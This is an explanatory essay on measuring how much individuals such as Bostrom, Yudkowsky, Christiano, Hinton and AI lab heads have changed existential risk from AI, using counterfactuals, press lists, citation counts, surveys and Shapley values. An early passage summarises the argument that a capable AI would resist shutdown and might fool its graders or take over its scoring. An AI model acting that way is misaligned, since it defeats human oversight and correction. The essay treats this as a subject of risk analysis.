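# Judging one person's impact on existential risk from AI

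## What does it mean to say that one person changed the risk?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the chance that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Fairly few people study, build and regulate these systems, and it is often claimed that one of them has done more than another to lower or raise this risk. Such claims are about a person's impact, which means how much that person raised or lowered the risk.

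The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) applies the term to anything that threatens the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. People could therefore live through an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Hilary Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) gives the example of a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to take lasting control of the world and keeps most future people in misery. Under this definition, somebody who worked only against AI-assisted dictatorship could have a large impact on existential risk without affecting the risk of extinction.

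The older argument that AI might cause an existential catastrophe, as Burden et al. (2023) reconstruct it in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, starts from a machine that pursues goals and is far more capable than people. Such a machine would better achieve almost any goal by gathering resources and keeping anyone from switching it off, so its designers would have to choose and instil the goal with great care. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Modern training makes this worry more concrete, because developers reward a system for outputs that score well, and a capable enough system might score best by fooling its graders or taking control of the scoring. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, adds that he thinks six months could bring more progress in algorithms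 than the past decade did, once AI systems can do AI research themselves. That would leave little time to correct a mistake.

Critics have attacked several steps of this argument. Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, objects that even if most possible designs for a capable machine would seek power, we can infer little from that about the designs engineers will choose. He points out that most conceivable aeroplanes have a window open somewhere, yet real ones fly with their windows shut. Burden et al. think the argument remains plausible despite the objections. The most complete assessment they knew of in 2023 put the chance of a catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%.

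### Impact as a change in probability

A person's impact on existential risk is *p*₁ − *p*₀, where *p*₁ is the probability of existential catastrophe given everything the person did, and *p*₀ is the probability had they done none of it. The person lowered the risk if the difference is negative and raised it if the difference is positive. It is hard to estimate *p*₀ because nobody can observe the world without the person's work, and somebody else might have done the same work there a year later.

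Suppose that a researcher's work lowers the risk of extinction from 20% to 19.9%. With about eight billion people alive, that one-in-a-thousand reduction saves eight million lives on average, counting only people alive today. Bostrom takes 10¹⁶ future lives as a conservative figure for what Earth alone could support, which would make the same reduction worth ten trillion lives. Greaves notes that philosophers disagree about how much weight future people should have, but the eight million figure doesn't depend on the answer, so the researcher has had an enormous impact if the risk estimate is right.

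No later observation could confirm that a researcher had lowered the risk from 20% to 19.9%, because the catastrophe happens once or not at all. If humanity avoids catastrophe, that outcome was 80% likely without her and 80.1% likely with her. An observer who began evenly split on whether her work had this effect would end up 50.03% confident that it did. Medical researchers overcome such weak evidence by repetition. By their usual conventions (a 5% rate of false alarms and an 80% chance of catching a real effect), a trial that could detect this drop would need about two and a half million worlds with the researcher and as many without her. The bad outcome is no easier to learn from. Bostrom remarked in a footnote to his 2002 paper *Existential risks* that a bet on human extinction is foolish, since the winner could never collect. Even survivors may not know what has happened to them. Greaves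 points out that people living under an apparently permanent dictatorship could not be certain that it was permanent.

"Probability" here means something close to reasonable belief. Bostrom means the confidence an ideally reasonable observer would have on the available evidence, and he concedes that the estimates common when he wrote, 10–20% for all existential risks in this century, relied heavily on subjective judgement. That makes it easy to mistake a change in someone's estimate for a change in the risk. On 9 September 2026 Christiano put the risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% for the next year and 15% for the next three, and said that the numbers expressed his beliefs and did not come from a model. Ten weeks later, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1% (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). That phrase is loose,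 but the two one-year estimates differ by about six percentage points, sixty times the whole effect in the example above. His estimate had changed because of new evidence, including hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

An event can raise our estimate of a risk without raising the risk itself. Greaves gives the example of a dictatorship that secretly makes itself permanent and is found out years later. The discovery is dreadful news, but it doesn't cause the catastrophe, which happened on the day of the takeover. Similarly, someone who persuades the world that AI is dangerous raises everyone's estimate of the danger, but this doesn't by itself raise the danger. Measuring a person's impact requires comparing two possible histories, with and without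 their actions, on the same evidence. Comparing this year's forecasts with last year's doesn't measure it, because the evidence may have changed in between.

One also has to hold the event and the period fixed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that a single extinction probability can look more precise than it is if its time horizon, assumptions and outcome are not specified. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20%, reported by the commentator Andrew Doyle, is for extinction within thirty years. Christiano's 15% is for loss of control within three years, so the difference between the two figures is meaningless.

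There is a nastier difficulty. Any estimate of impact rests on an argument, and the argument may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made this point about very small risks, with the safety calculations for the Large Hadron Collider as their test case. An expert who calculates the probability of a disaster *X* really gives its probability on the condition that the argument, *A*, is sound. The full probability is

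P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*),

and when a flaw in the argument is much likelier than the disaster it describes, the second term can swamp the first. Estimates of a person's impact are usually small numbers too, so the same arithmetic bites. Say a judge is 95% sure that the researcher took 0.1 points off the risk, but allows a 5% chance that the work added 2 points, perhaps by speeding up AI development. The expected impact is 0.95 × (−0.1) + 0.05 × 2 = +0.005 points. The judge is nearly certain that she helped and should still expect, on balance, a very slight harm.

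### The chain from idea to outcome

Nobody can observe one person's impact on the risk, so everyone who compares individuals uses proxies, which are things that can be counted, such as citations or press coverage. Different proxies come from different steps between an idea and a change in the risk. First, somebody has an idea and other people pay attention to it. Then somebody turns it into a workable measure, such as a training method, a safety test or a clause in a law. If people with authority adopt the measure, the risk may change.

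A case from outside AI shows most of the chain. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) recounts how, in the early 1980s, some scientists came to fear that firestorms after a nuclear war would fill the upper atmosphere with soot, block the sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. Richard Turco named this "nuclear winter". The astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues modelled it in the journal *Science*, and Sagan deliberately published popular pieces before the paper came out, including a magazine cover story, to reach politicians and the public. In 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev told Ronald Reagan that Sagan had been a major influence on ending proliferation. Evidence of one person's influence is seldom better than this remark from one leader to another. Yet nobody can work out from it how much less likely nuclear war became, or what Gorbachev would have done if the other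 scientists had published without Sagan.

Success at one link is weak evidence of success at the next. In 2003 the cosmologist Martin Rees gave civilisation about even odds of surviving the century. Beard and Torres think the figure has little scientific value, yet it drew both scholars and the public to the subject. Burden et al. suggest only that the publicity around Bostrom's widely read book *Superintelligence* (2014) may have contributed to the growth in research and funding that followed. The proxies that are easiest to count, such as citations and sales, usually come from early in the chain, far from the outcome. A law or a postponed training run is much closer to the outcome, but many people usually contribute to it. Dividing the credit among them requires a rule such as the Shapley value, which averages what each person adds over every order in which the contributors could have joined.

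### Four kinds of contribution

Agenda-setting means getting researchers, founders and funders to treat a question as important and to frame it in a certain way. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, are obvious examples, and Burden et al. build their account of the field's first decade around them. Yudkowsky asked how one would design a "Friendly AI" and whose values it should serve. Bostrom argued that high intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, and illustrated the danger with a machine that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and turns the Earth into paperclips.

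Public advocacy tries to change what the public and politicians believe or demand. Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 and has since become one of the best-known people warning about the danger from AI. The Toronto lecture series named after him is a clear example of advocacy. Wells (2026) records in *Driverless* that Christiano opened the 2026 lectures by announcing a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems would "call the shots" and no human, not even a president, could stop them.

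Christiano's main work belongs under technical analysis, which is research on how AI systems could go wrong and what would prevent it, including forecasts and research strategy. He described how people might gradually lose control as society hands more and more tasks to systems that pursue slightly wrong objectives. He also worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers. Accounts differ even on how much he contributed to RLHF. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, credits him with "foundational work" on it. Patel wrote in his introduction that Christiano invented it, but said in the recording that he helped invent it.

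An institutional position is a post that carries authority over money, models, laws or staff. Sam Altman heads OpenAI, Dario Amodei heads Anthropic and Demis Hassabis heads Google DeepMind. Each can speed up or hold back some of the most capable AI systems.

One person can make several of these kinds of contribution. Hinton's neural networks made today's AI possible, and he later began to warn about it. Altman and Amodei write essays for the public. Christiano has done research, evaluated models for the US government and lectured to general audiences, and in September 2026 he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee. People disagree about whether his joining raises or lowers the risk. Christiano wrote that OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it rose to the occasion. In a reply to *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* on the forum LessWrong,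 a critic who had also been affiliated with the company wrote that such ties had led safety researchers, including the critic, to behave with low integrity.

### A short timeline

- 2000: Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, at first in order to build safe advanced AI. It later turned to the dangers, and in 2012 became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.
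- 2002: Bostrom published the paper from which Beard and Torres date existential risk studies as a unified field. Three years later he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.
- 2010: Hassabis and two partners founded DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014.
- 2012: Faster hardware let researchers train much larger neural networks, and AI began its current run of progress.
- 2014: *Superintelligence* took the subject to a wide audience, with praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk.
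- 2015: Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI. Whether early warnings about AI helped to bring the company about, and whether that was a good thing, people still dispute.
- 2021: Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic.
- 2022–2023: OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The following May hundreds of experts, with Hinton, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis among them, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.
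- 2025: Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller. In a post for its first anniversary, under the same title, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) mention that a congressman held the book up in the chamber.
- 2026: On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Hours earlier Amodei had asked for a "speed limit" on AI development and put off the training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

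## Who has tried to rank these people, and what do the rankings measure?

People arguing about whose work on AI mattered most can point to magazine lists, citation counts and one unusually detailed survey. These all measure early steps between an idea and a change in existential risk, and don't show whether a person's influence lowered or raised that risk.

### Press lists

The best-known list is the TIME100 AI, which TIME magazine has published every year since 2023. According to The Express Tribune's *TIME names 100 most influential people in AI for 2026* (2026), TIME presents the latest edition as the 100 people with the greatest influence on the development and direction of AI worldwide. TIME doesn't number the names but sorts them into Leaders, Innovators, Shapers and Thinkers. These categories had 26, 25, 25 and 24 people in 2026, according to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *吴泳铭、李飞飞登《时代》百大AI人物封面，华为何庭波共11位华人上榜*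 (2026). The nearly even split is a reason not to take the list literally. If the 60 most influential people in AI all ran companies, keeping that split would mean replacing most of them with less influential people of other kinds.

Jacobs (2023), TIME's editor-in-chief, explained the first selection in a letter to readers, *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI*. Editors and reporters spent months collecting recommendations from dozens of sources, then cut hundreds of nominations down to 100. They interviewed nearly everyone they chose. Naina Bajekal, the executive editor in charge, said they wanted to cover industry leaders, outsiders grappling with ethical questions, and innovators who use AI on social problems, so variety was a goal from the start. Jacobs mentions no scoring rule that an outsider could use to check the choices.

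For the second list, TIME's editors also consulted people on the first one and looked for "the best new additions" to what the magazine calls its community of AI leaders (TIME, 2024). Ninety-one of the 100 names were new. In 2025, TIME's staff reviewed the year's main AI stories and asked experts and industry leaders for suggestions, according to Climate Change AI (2025), a nonprofit whose co-founder made the list. 凤凰网 found eleven Chinese or ethnically Chinese people on the 2026 list, nine of them newcomers.

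Because TIME favors new names, a person's absence from its list means very little. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang and Lisa Su snubbed by TIME’s 2026 list* (2026) criticized TIME for leaving out the heads of Nvidia and AMD, the two dominant makers of the chips used to train AI. Huang had appeared on all three earlier lists, and TIME had made him one of its joint Persons of the Year for 2025. His decisions almost certainly still mattered to AI in 2026, but Nvidia's only representative on that year's list was its head of sustainability.

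The same caution applies to people known for work on existential risk. TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2023* (2023) came out a few months after the one-sentence statement on extinction. It listed Altman, Hassabis, Musk and the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei under Leaders, and Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, under Shapers. Yudkowsky and Christiano were also on the list. Jacobs singled out Hinton and the 18-year-old Sneha Revanur, who led a youth movement for ethical AI. The following year, TIME's Thinkers included a group of safety researchers, including Jan Leike, Chris Olah, Beth Barnes, Geoffrey Irving and Katja Grace.

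The company heads were the most stable part of TIME's list between 2023 and 2026. Six of the 26 Leaders in *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2026* (2026) had also been Leaders in 2023: Altman, Musk, both Amodeis, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Google DeepMind's Lila Ibrahim. Hassabis was no longer among the Leaders. Altman and Brockman, who had separate entries in 2023, now shared one with OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen. TIME did not say which of the three had done more, which somebody comparing individuals would want to know.

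Others made the 2026 list for warning about AI or trying to make it safer. One was the physicist Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks. In a profile of Tegmark, Khalid (2026) mentions the institute's 2023 letter asking companies to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4, its October 2025 letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, and the safety grades it gives AI companies. Anthropic got the highest grade in summer 2026, a C+. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, took charge in March of a new arm of the company that tells the public what it is learning about AI. Perrigo (2026) reports that Clark's first major act there was to say publicly that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI development that accelerates without human involvement, could be two years away. The list also included Ilya Sutskever, co-founder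 of Safe Superintelligence, and Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who set up a team to evaluate models and write a framework for managing their risks.

These profiles document activity well but give almost no evidence of impact. Tegmark told Khalid that US policymaking had shifted more in three months than in the previous decade. Khalid links the change to public worry about jobs, data centres and children's use of AI, and the open letters may have contributed little to that worry. Perrigo reports that Clark hoped the warning would lead policymakers to consider options outside their usual toolbox, but gives no example of one who did.

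#### What the critics say

The fullest criticism of the 2026 list comes from the commentary site The State of AI (2026), which argues that the word "influential" covers too much. Liang Mong Song is on the list because, as joint head of the chipmaker SMIC, he makes decisions that limit which chips China can produce. Paris Hilton is on it because an enormous number of people hear what she says about AI. There is no common unit for comparing his authority over a scarce resource with her audience.

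For judging existential risk, it matters even more whether a person's influence raises or lowers the risk. Senator Bernie Sanders, who is also on the 2026 list, told TIME that "we have to stop the development of superintelligence", which Altman's company is trying to build. If one of them raised the risk by as much as the other lowered it, their effects would cancel out, but both would still be listed as influential.

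The State of AI also objects to the nominations. When editors ask established people whom to include, the answers partly reflect whom those people would like to see honoured. Fame also comes well after the work that earned it, so whoever turns out to matter most in 2027 is probably still unknown to the people TIME consults. I think this delay is the more damaging problem for existential risk, where the early work came from a handful of people hardly anybody had heard of.

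Two writers drew opposite conclusions from the same names. The Russian journalist Вильтовский (2026), in *Time назвал 100 самых влиятельных людей в сфере ИИ*, took the absence of Huang, Mark Zuckerberg and others as a sign that attention had moved from suppliers of computing power to people who build applications. The State of AI said the Leaders section was now full of people who own physical things such as chip plants and data centres, whereas in 2023 it had been mostly lab founders and academics. Neither reading is well supported. TIME had listed two of The State of AI's nine examples under Innovators, and the Leaders of 2023 already included Huang, the head of Intel's data-centre business and several investors, but hardly any academics.

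TIME also has commercial ties to the people it covers. Its owners, Marc and Lynne Benioff, have invested in AI startups, and Salesforce, which Marc Benioff runs, has invested in Anthropic. TIME discloses both sets of investments. Deloitte sponsored the 2026 list, and its consulting chief was due to speak alongside honourees at a TIME dinner in September. The State of AI found no sign that sponsors affect who gets chosen, but it criticises TIME for making money by bringing the industry together, with guests drawn from the list.

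A magazine can also create the influence it later measures. In March 2023, TIME published an essay by Yudkowsky. According to Jacobs's account of the discussion in the White House briefing room, the essay led a reporter to ask about AI policy there. Six months later, the magazine named Yudkowsky one of the 100 most influential people in AI. The attention was real, but if another magazine's editors had been reading TIME, their list would not be independent evidence of it.

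### Citation counts

Citation counts combine thousands of separate decisions by researchers. The simplest measure is the total number of times other publications cite a person's work. The h-index, which the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed in 2005, is the largest number *h* such that the person has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. Somebody with 40 papers, each cited 40 times, has 1,600 citations and an h-index of 40, while somebody with a single paper cited 10,000 times has an h-index of 1. The two measures rank these people in opposite orders, and neither measures how much a person's work affected existential risk from AI.

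*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), an early and heavily cited paper on RLHF, had six authors, including Christiano, Leike, Dario Amodei and the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. Its citations are decent evidence that the method spread among researchers, but each citation counts in full for all six authors. Each also counts the same whether the citing paper uses RLHF to make a model safer, uses it to make a chatbot more popular, or argues that the method teaches models to flatter their graders.

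Citation counts miss much of what these people do. Christiano published his 2026 risk estimates in a personal statement online, Clark made his forecast about recursive self-improvement in a public declaration as a company executive, and Hogarth's taskforce work was a government job. Google Scholar includes some reports and forum posts, but unevenly. Citations capture even less of the work done inside companies, because outsiders can't cite findings they have never seen. Clark's institute exists to release "information that only Anthropic knows". Hinton would rank near the top by citations, but his come overwhelmingly from his research on neural networks, which may have raised the risk. He has given his warnings mostly in interviews and talks.

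### The 2020 Open Philanthropy survey

A more direct approach is to ask people in the field what influenced them. In 2020, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of work on AI risk, surveyed 217 people in or near longtermist work, which aims to improve the very long-run future, often by reducing existential risk. Open Philanthropy invited people it thought were already doing valuable work of this kind or were likely to, so the sample was not random.

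The survey gave respondents a list of 34 possible influences on their path, including organisations and particular authors' writing. An answer scored +1, +3 or +10 depending on how much the influence had helped, and −1, −3 or −10 if it had done harm. Open Philanthropy also weighted each respondent by how much good it expected that person's career to do.

The weights can change a score substantially. Suppose three people rate the same book. Ana, with a weight of 5, gives it +10. Ben and Chloe, each with a weight of 1, give it +3 and −1. The plain average is (10 + 3 − 1) / 3 = 4. The weighted average is (5 × 10 + 3 − 1) / 7, or about 7.4. The book's score nearly doubles because the funder thinks highly of Ana's prospects. Weighting makes sense if the aim is to find out what produces valuable careers, but it makes a measure of what influenced people depend partly on the funder's opinion of them.

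Some authors' written work scored about as high as whole organisations in the survey. This is the best evidence in any of these rankings that one person can have an outsized effect on the field, since an organisation may employ dozens of people and spend millions of dollars a year. Direct contact with specific people received about 30% of the credit on one of the survey's metrics. The best of the listed influences scored about 40 times as high as the worst. The survey's authors had expected a larger gap and thought differences of more than a hundredfold plausible.

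All of these figures describe influence on careers. They would apply to existential risk only if those careers lowered it, which the survey couldn't test. The survey also included only success stories. If a book led 50 respondents into safety research and persuaded one other reader to found a company that sped up AI development, the 50 would report a benefit, but the founder would probably never have been invited to respond. These scores therefore can't show whether Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's writings had such an effect on the founders of AI companies.

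Respondents also gave different answers when they chose from the list than when they answered unprompted. This is unsurprising, because a list reminds people of things they had forgotten but can leave out a friend or teacher who influenced them. Neither method is clearly more accurate, since people answering unprompted may forget a podcast that slowly changed their minds, while people given a list may tick a famous book because it seems like something that should have influenced them.

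Open Philanthropy also asked respondents to judge its own contribution. The field depended heavily on its money, so respondents who hoped for a grant had a reason to be polite. The results are now six years old, and many people working on AI risk entered the field after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. A February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders is more recent, but it mainly covers which kinds of work they value.

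### Do a few people account for most of the impact?

Many people in this field believe that a few individuals account for most of the impact. A reasonable argument for this is that turning an idea into an outcome takes several steps, and if success requires all of them, a person's advantages at each step multiply. Someone twice as good as a colleague at each of five steps would have 2⁵ = 32 times the impact, a gap that would be hard to guess from meeting them both.

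The survey's fortyfold difference is weak support for this, because a ratio of best to worst gives almost no information about how the total is divided. If one of the 34 influences scored 40 and the other 33 scored 1, the top one would have 55% of the total. If 33 scored 40 and one scored 1, the ratio would be the same, but each of the top ones would have about 3%. The ratio also depends heavily on the weakest influence, so adding one nearly useless influence to the list could push it past a hundred.

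The scale also caps how much any influence can score with one person. Before weighting, a newsletter that gave all 217 respondents a slight push would score 217, while a mentor who changed the course of 20 careers would score 200, or 10 for each. If the mentor's effect on each career was really a hundred times the newsletter's, the scale would record it as only ten times as large, and true impact could be far more concentrated than the scores. So the smaller-than-expected gap doesn't refute the belief either.

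The 30% of credit that went to direct contact is ambiguous too. It shows that particular people matter, but not whether this personal influence is widely spread or concentrated in a few of them. The respondents may have been thinking of a hundred different friends and colleagues, most of them unknown outside their own circle, or mostly of the same five people.

Better evidence on whether stars are irreplaceable comes from biology and medicine, where economists have studied what happens when a leading scientist dies unexpectedly. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) followed the collaborators of 112 such scientists and found a lasting 5 to 8% fall in their quality-adjusted output. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) found that after a star died, outsiders published more in that scientist's area, and that their papers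 were especially likely to become highly cited. The fields did not collapse, and some of the stars' prominence had apparently come at the expense of others who could have done important work.

It is unclear how far this applies to AI risk. The life sciences have many trained people ready to fill a gap. In the early 2000s hardly anyone worked on the dangers of advanced AI, and a missing person might have left a gap for years. The field is much larger today, so the belief that a few individuals are decisive may be truer of its founders than of anyone who joins now.

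The usual claim that one person has "most of the impact" also makes sense only if everyone changes the risk in the same direction. Suppose one person lowers the risk by 3 percentage points, a second raises it by 2.5 and a third lowers it by 0.5. Together they have lowered it by 1 point, and the first person accounts for 300% of that. Adding up the sizes of the effects and ignoring their direction gives the first person half of a total of 6 points, but it also credits the second person, who raised the risk, with more than 40% of the impact.

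## How can credit be divided when many people contributed?

Adding up several people's impacts is harder when none of them could have succeeded alone. A safety law usually needs somebody to work out the danger, somebody to make politicians care about it and somebody with the authority to act. All three may be right to believe that the law would have failed without their own contribution.

### Counterfactual impact and replaceability

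The difference *p*₁ − *p*₀ is an example of a counterfactual impact, which is what happened minus what would have happened without a given person. To estimate it, one has to work out what everyone else would have done in the person's absence, which may differ from what they actually did. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* gives the example of a charity, AMF, that commits $1 million to mosquito nets and prompts the Gates Foundation to add $400,000. Without AMF, Gates would have spent that $400,000 on another project. If that project would have done half as much good per dollar, AMF's impact is worth $1.2 million of nets. This is AMF's own $1 million plus the $400,000 from Gates, minus the $200,000 worth of good that Gates would have done anyway.

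Often the most important factor is replaceability, the extent to which someone else would have done the same thing. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2014) imagines Sophie, a charity doctor who saves ten lives a week. If she had turned the job down, the charity would have hired a slightly less efficient doctor who would have saved nine, so Sophie's counterfactual impact is one life a week.

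The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill helped to found, taught this argument in its early years and later apologised for making it sound too simple. Its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) points out that an employer may find no suitable replacement, and that the best applicant may be much better than the second best. The person who would have taken the job also does something else, which may be just as useful. Replaceability makes Sophie's impact smaller than it looks, but finding out how much smaller requires research into the particular job, and half of a large effect is still large. 80,000 Hours also rejects replaceability as an excuse for doing harm, since it's wrong to shoot somebody even if a hitman is about to do so anyway. Some heads of AI companies use a similar argument when they say that others would build the technology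 if they did not.

### Being first at something that was about to happen

johnswentworth (2024), in *Leading The Parade*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares many famous discoverers to the person who marches in front of a band. If the leader wandered off into a side street, the band would be confused for a moment and then carry on along its route. Isaac Newton invented calculus, but Gottfried Leibniz invented it independently at about the same time, so mathematicians would have had it without Newton. Claude Shannon's theory of information is a likely exception. Others had laid its foundations about twenty years earlier, nobody had got much further since, and Shannon relied on no new data or instrument. Without Shannon, the theory might have taken decades longer.

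One person's impact therefore depends on how many years later the discovery would have come without them. For AI risk, the value of those years depends on when they fall. If a safety method halves a yearly risk of 1%, someone who brings it into use two years early lowers the total risk by about one percentage point, which is a very large impact. But if AI systems become dangerous only after the method would have arrived anyway, bringing it into use two years early doesn't reduce the risk.

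*Leading The Parade* also claims more broadly that most major scientific discoveries would have come fairly soon without their discoverers. If so, fame is a terrible proxy for impact. The claim is an impression from reading the history of science. Its author would like someone to go through a long list of discoveries and estimate how much later each would have come without its discoverer, but has never seen this done.

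Simultaneous discovery is also weaker evidence than it looks. Two people invented calculus, but this doesn't show that twenty could have. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace published the idea of natural selection together in 1858. Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* came out more than a year later, and apparently nobody else published the theory in between. But a rival who had just seen the idea in print had little reason to publish it again, so this is only weak evidence that nobody else would have found it. We would expect two discoverers if two people were each nearly certain to succeed, but also if twenty people each had a one-in-ten chance. Without the two who succeeded, nobody would have been left to make the discovery in the first case, while eighteen people would still have had a chance in the second.

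Newton alone made little difference to when calculus was developed, because Leibniz developed it independently. People disagree about what would have happened without both of them. If we calculate counterfactual impact one person at a time, each man's is roughly zero, even if together they brought calculus forward by a century.

### One law, three people

Suppose a safety law lowers existential risk by 0.1 percentage points, and call this 100 units of value. The law passes if an official acts and at least one of two others, an advocate and an analyst, makes the case for it. All three do their part. The law would have failed without the official, so the official's counterfactual impact is 100. The advocate's is 0 because the analyst's case would have been enough, and the analyst's is 0 for the same reason. Yet the law would also have failed if neither had made the case.

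The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, deals with this by averaging what each person adds over all the orders of joining. Three people can join in six orders:

| Order of joining | Official adds | Advocate adds | Analyst adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, advocate, analyst | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Official, analyst, advocate | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Advocate, official, analyst | 100 | 0 | 0 |
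| Advocate, analyst, official | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Analyst, official, advocate | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Analyst, advocate, official | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **66.7** | **16.7** | **16.7** |

For *n* contributors, the credit of person *i* is

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ],

where the sum runs over every group *S* that leaves out *i*, |*S*| is the number of people in the group, and *v*(*S*) is the value that the group would produce on its own. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. The advocate adds something only to a group that consists of the official alone. That happens in 1! × 1! / 3! = 1/6 of the orders, so the advocate gets 100/6, or 16.7.

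Now suppose that the law needs all three people. Removing any one of them defeats it, so each has a counterfactual impact of 100, and their impacts total 300 for a law worth 100. In the Shapley calculation, whoever joins last adds the full 100. Each person is last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets an average of 33.3. In the course slides *The Shapley Value*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham use a similar case to show that a group can't give all its members their full marginal contributions, because those contributions add up to more than the group produced.

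A total of 300 isn't necessarily a mistake. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* describes a debater who wins by two judges' votes to one. The debater and both judges in the majority were each necessary for the win. People's counterfactual impacts don't have to add up to the total effect. But if the official, the advocate and the analyst each report 100 units to the same funder, the funder may wrongly conclude that its grants produced 300 units in total.

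### Why use the Shapley value?

The usual justification for the Shapley value is that no other rule satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to the total value, which is 100 for the law.
- Symmetry: two people who would add the same amount to every group get equal credit, as the advocate and the analyst do.
- Null player: somebody who would add nothing to any group gets no credit.
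- Additivity: a person's credit for two projects taken together is the sum of their credits for each.

Neyman (1989) proved in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* that it is enough to impose these axioms on the project at hand and on those one can build by adding and subtracting its parts, rather than on every imaginable project.

The axioms allow only one division of credit for the law. For every possible group, the law has the same value as two simpler projects minus a third, each worth 100. The first project needs the official and the advocate, the second needs the official and the analyst, and the third needs all three people. The third is subtracted because, when all three people take part, the first two are worth 200, which is 100 more than the law. Within each project, the people it needs are interchangeable and anyone else is a null player, so symmetry and efficiency require an equal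 split among the people it needs. Additivity then gives the official 50 + 50 − 33.3 = 66.7, and the advocate and the analyst 50 − 33.3 = 16.7 each.

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues for replacing simple counterfactual impact with the Shapley value, partly because counterfactual impact can lead people to cooperate on the wrong things. Suppose that Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Together they could fund a $2,000 project worth 15 units, or each could fund a separate $1,000 project worth 10. Each would have a counterfactual impact of 15 with the joint project and 10 with a separate one, even though the joint project produces only 15 units in total and the two separate projects produce 20. The Shapley value gives each of them 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so it favours the better plan.

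The Shapley value also assigns responsibility for harm that any one of several people would have caused. In another of Sempere's examples, ten people each release a copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and the first release alone causes all ten million units of damage. Each person's counterfactual impact is zero, because the other nine would have released it anyway, but each person's Shapley value is one million units of damage. Newton and Leibniz would likewise each get half the credit for calculus, if nobody else could have invented it.

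### Objections to the Shapley value

Giving every order the same weight is a choice. If officials only respond to cases that others have already made, one might count only the two orders in which the official comes last, which would give the official all 100 units. If instead the official had wanted such a law for years and was waiting for somebody to justify it, one might count only the two orders in which the official comes first, which would give the advocate and the analyst 50 each and the official nothing. Either weighting gives up symmetry, because the three people would get unequal shares even if the law needed all of them. That is a real drawback, but a historian who knows the order in which people actually contributed may see no reason to average over the other five.

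The answer also depends on who counts as one contributor. If the advocate and the analyst merge into a single organisation, that organisation and the official each get 50, because the law needs both. The merger raises the pair's joint share from 33.3 to 50, although they did the same work. If the law needs all three people, merging instead cuts the pair's joint share from 66.7 to 50. In Sempere's example of a vaccination campaign, a charity that sends out reminders gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one body, but for only about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies that are all necessary. Any claim that one person did more than another depends on the same kind of choice. For example, a founder's share of what a company achieved depends on whether the rest of the company counts as one contributor or as two thousand.

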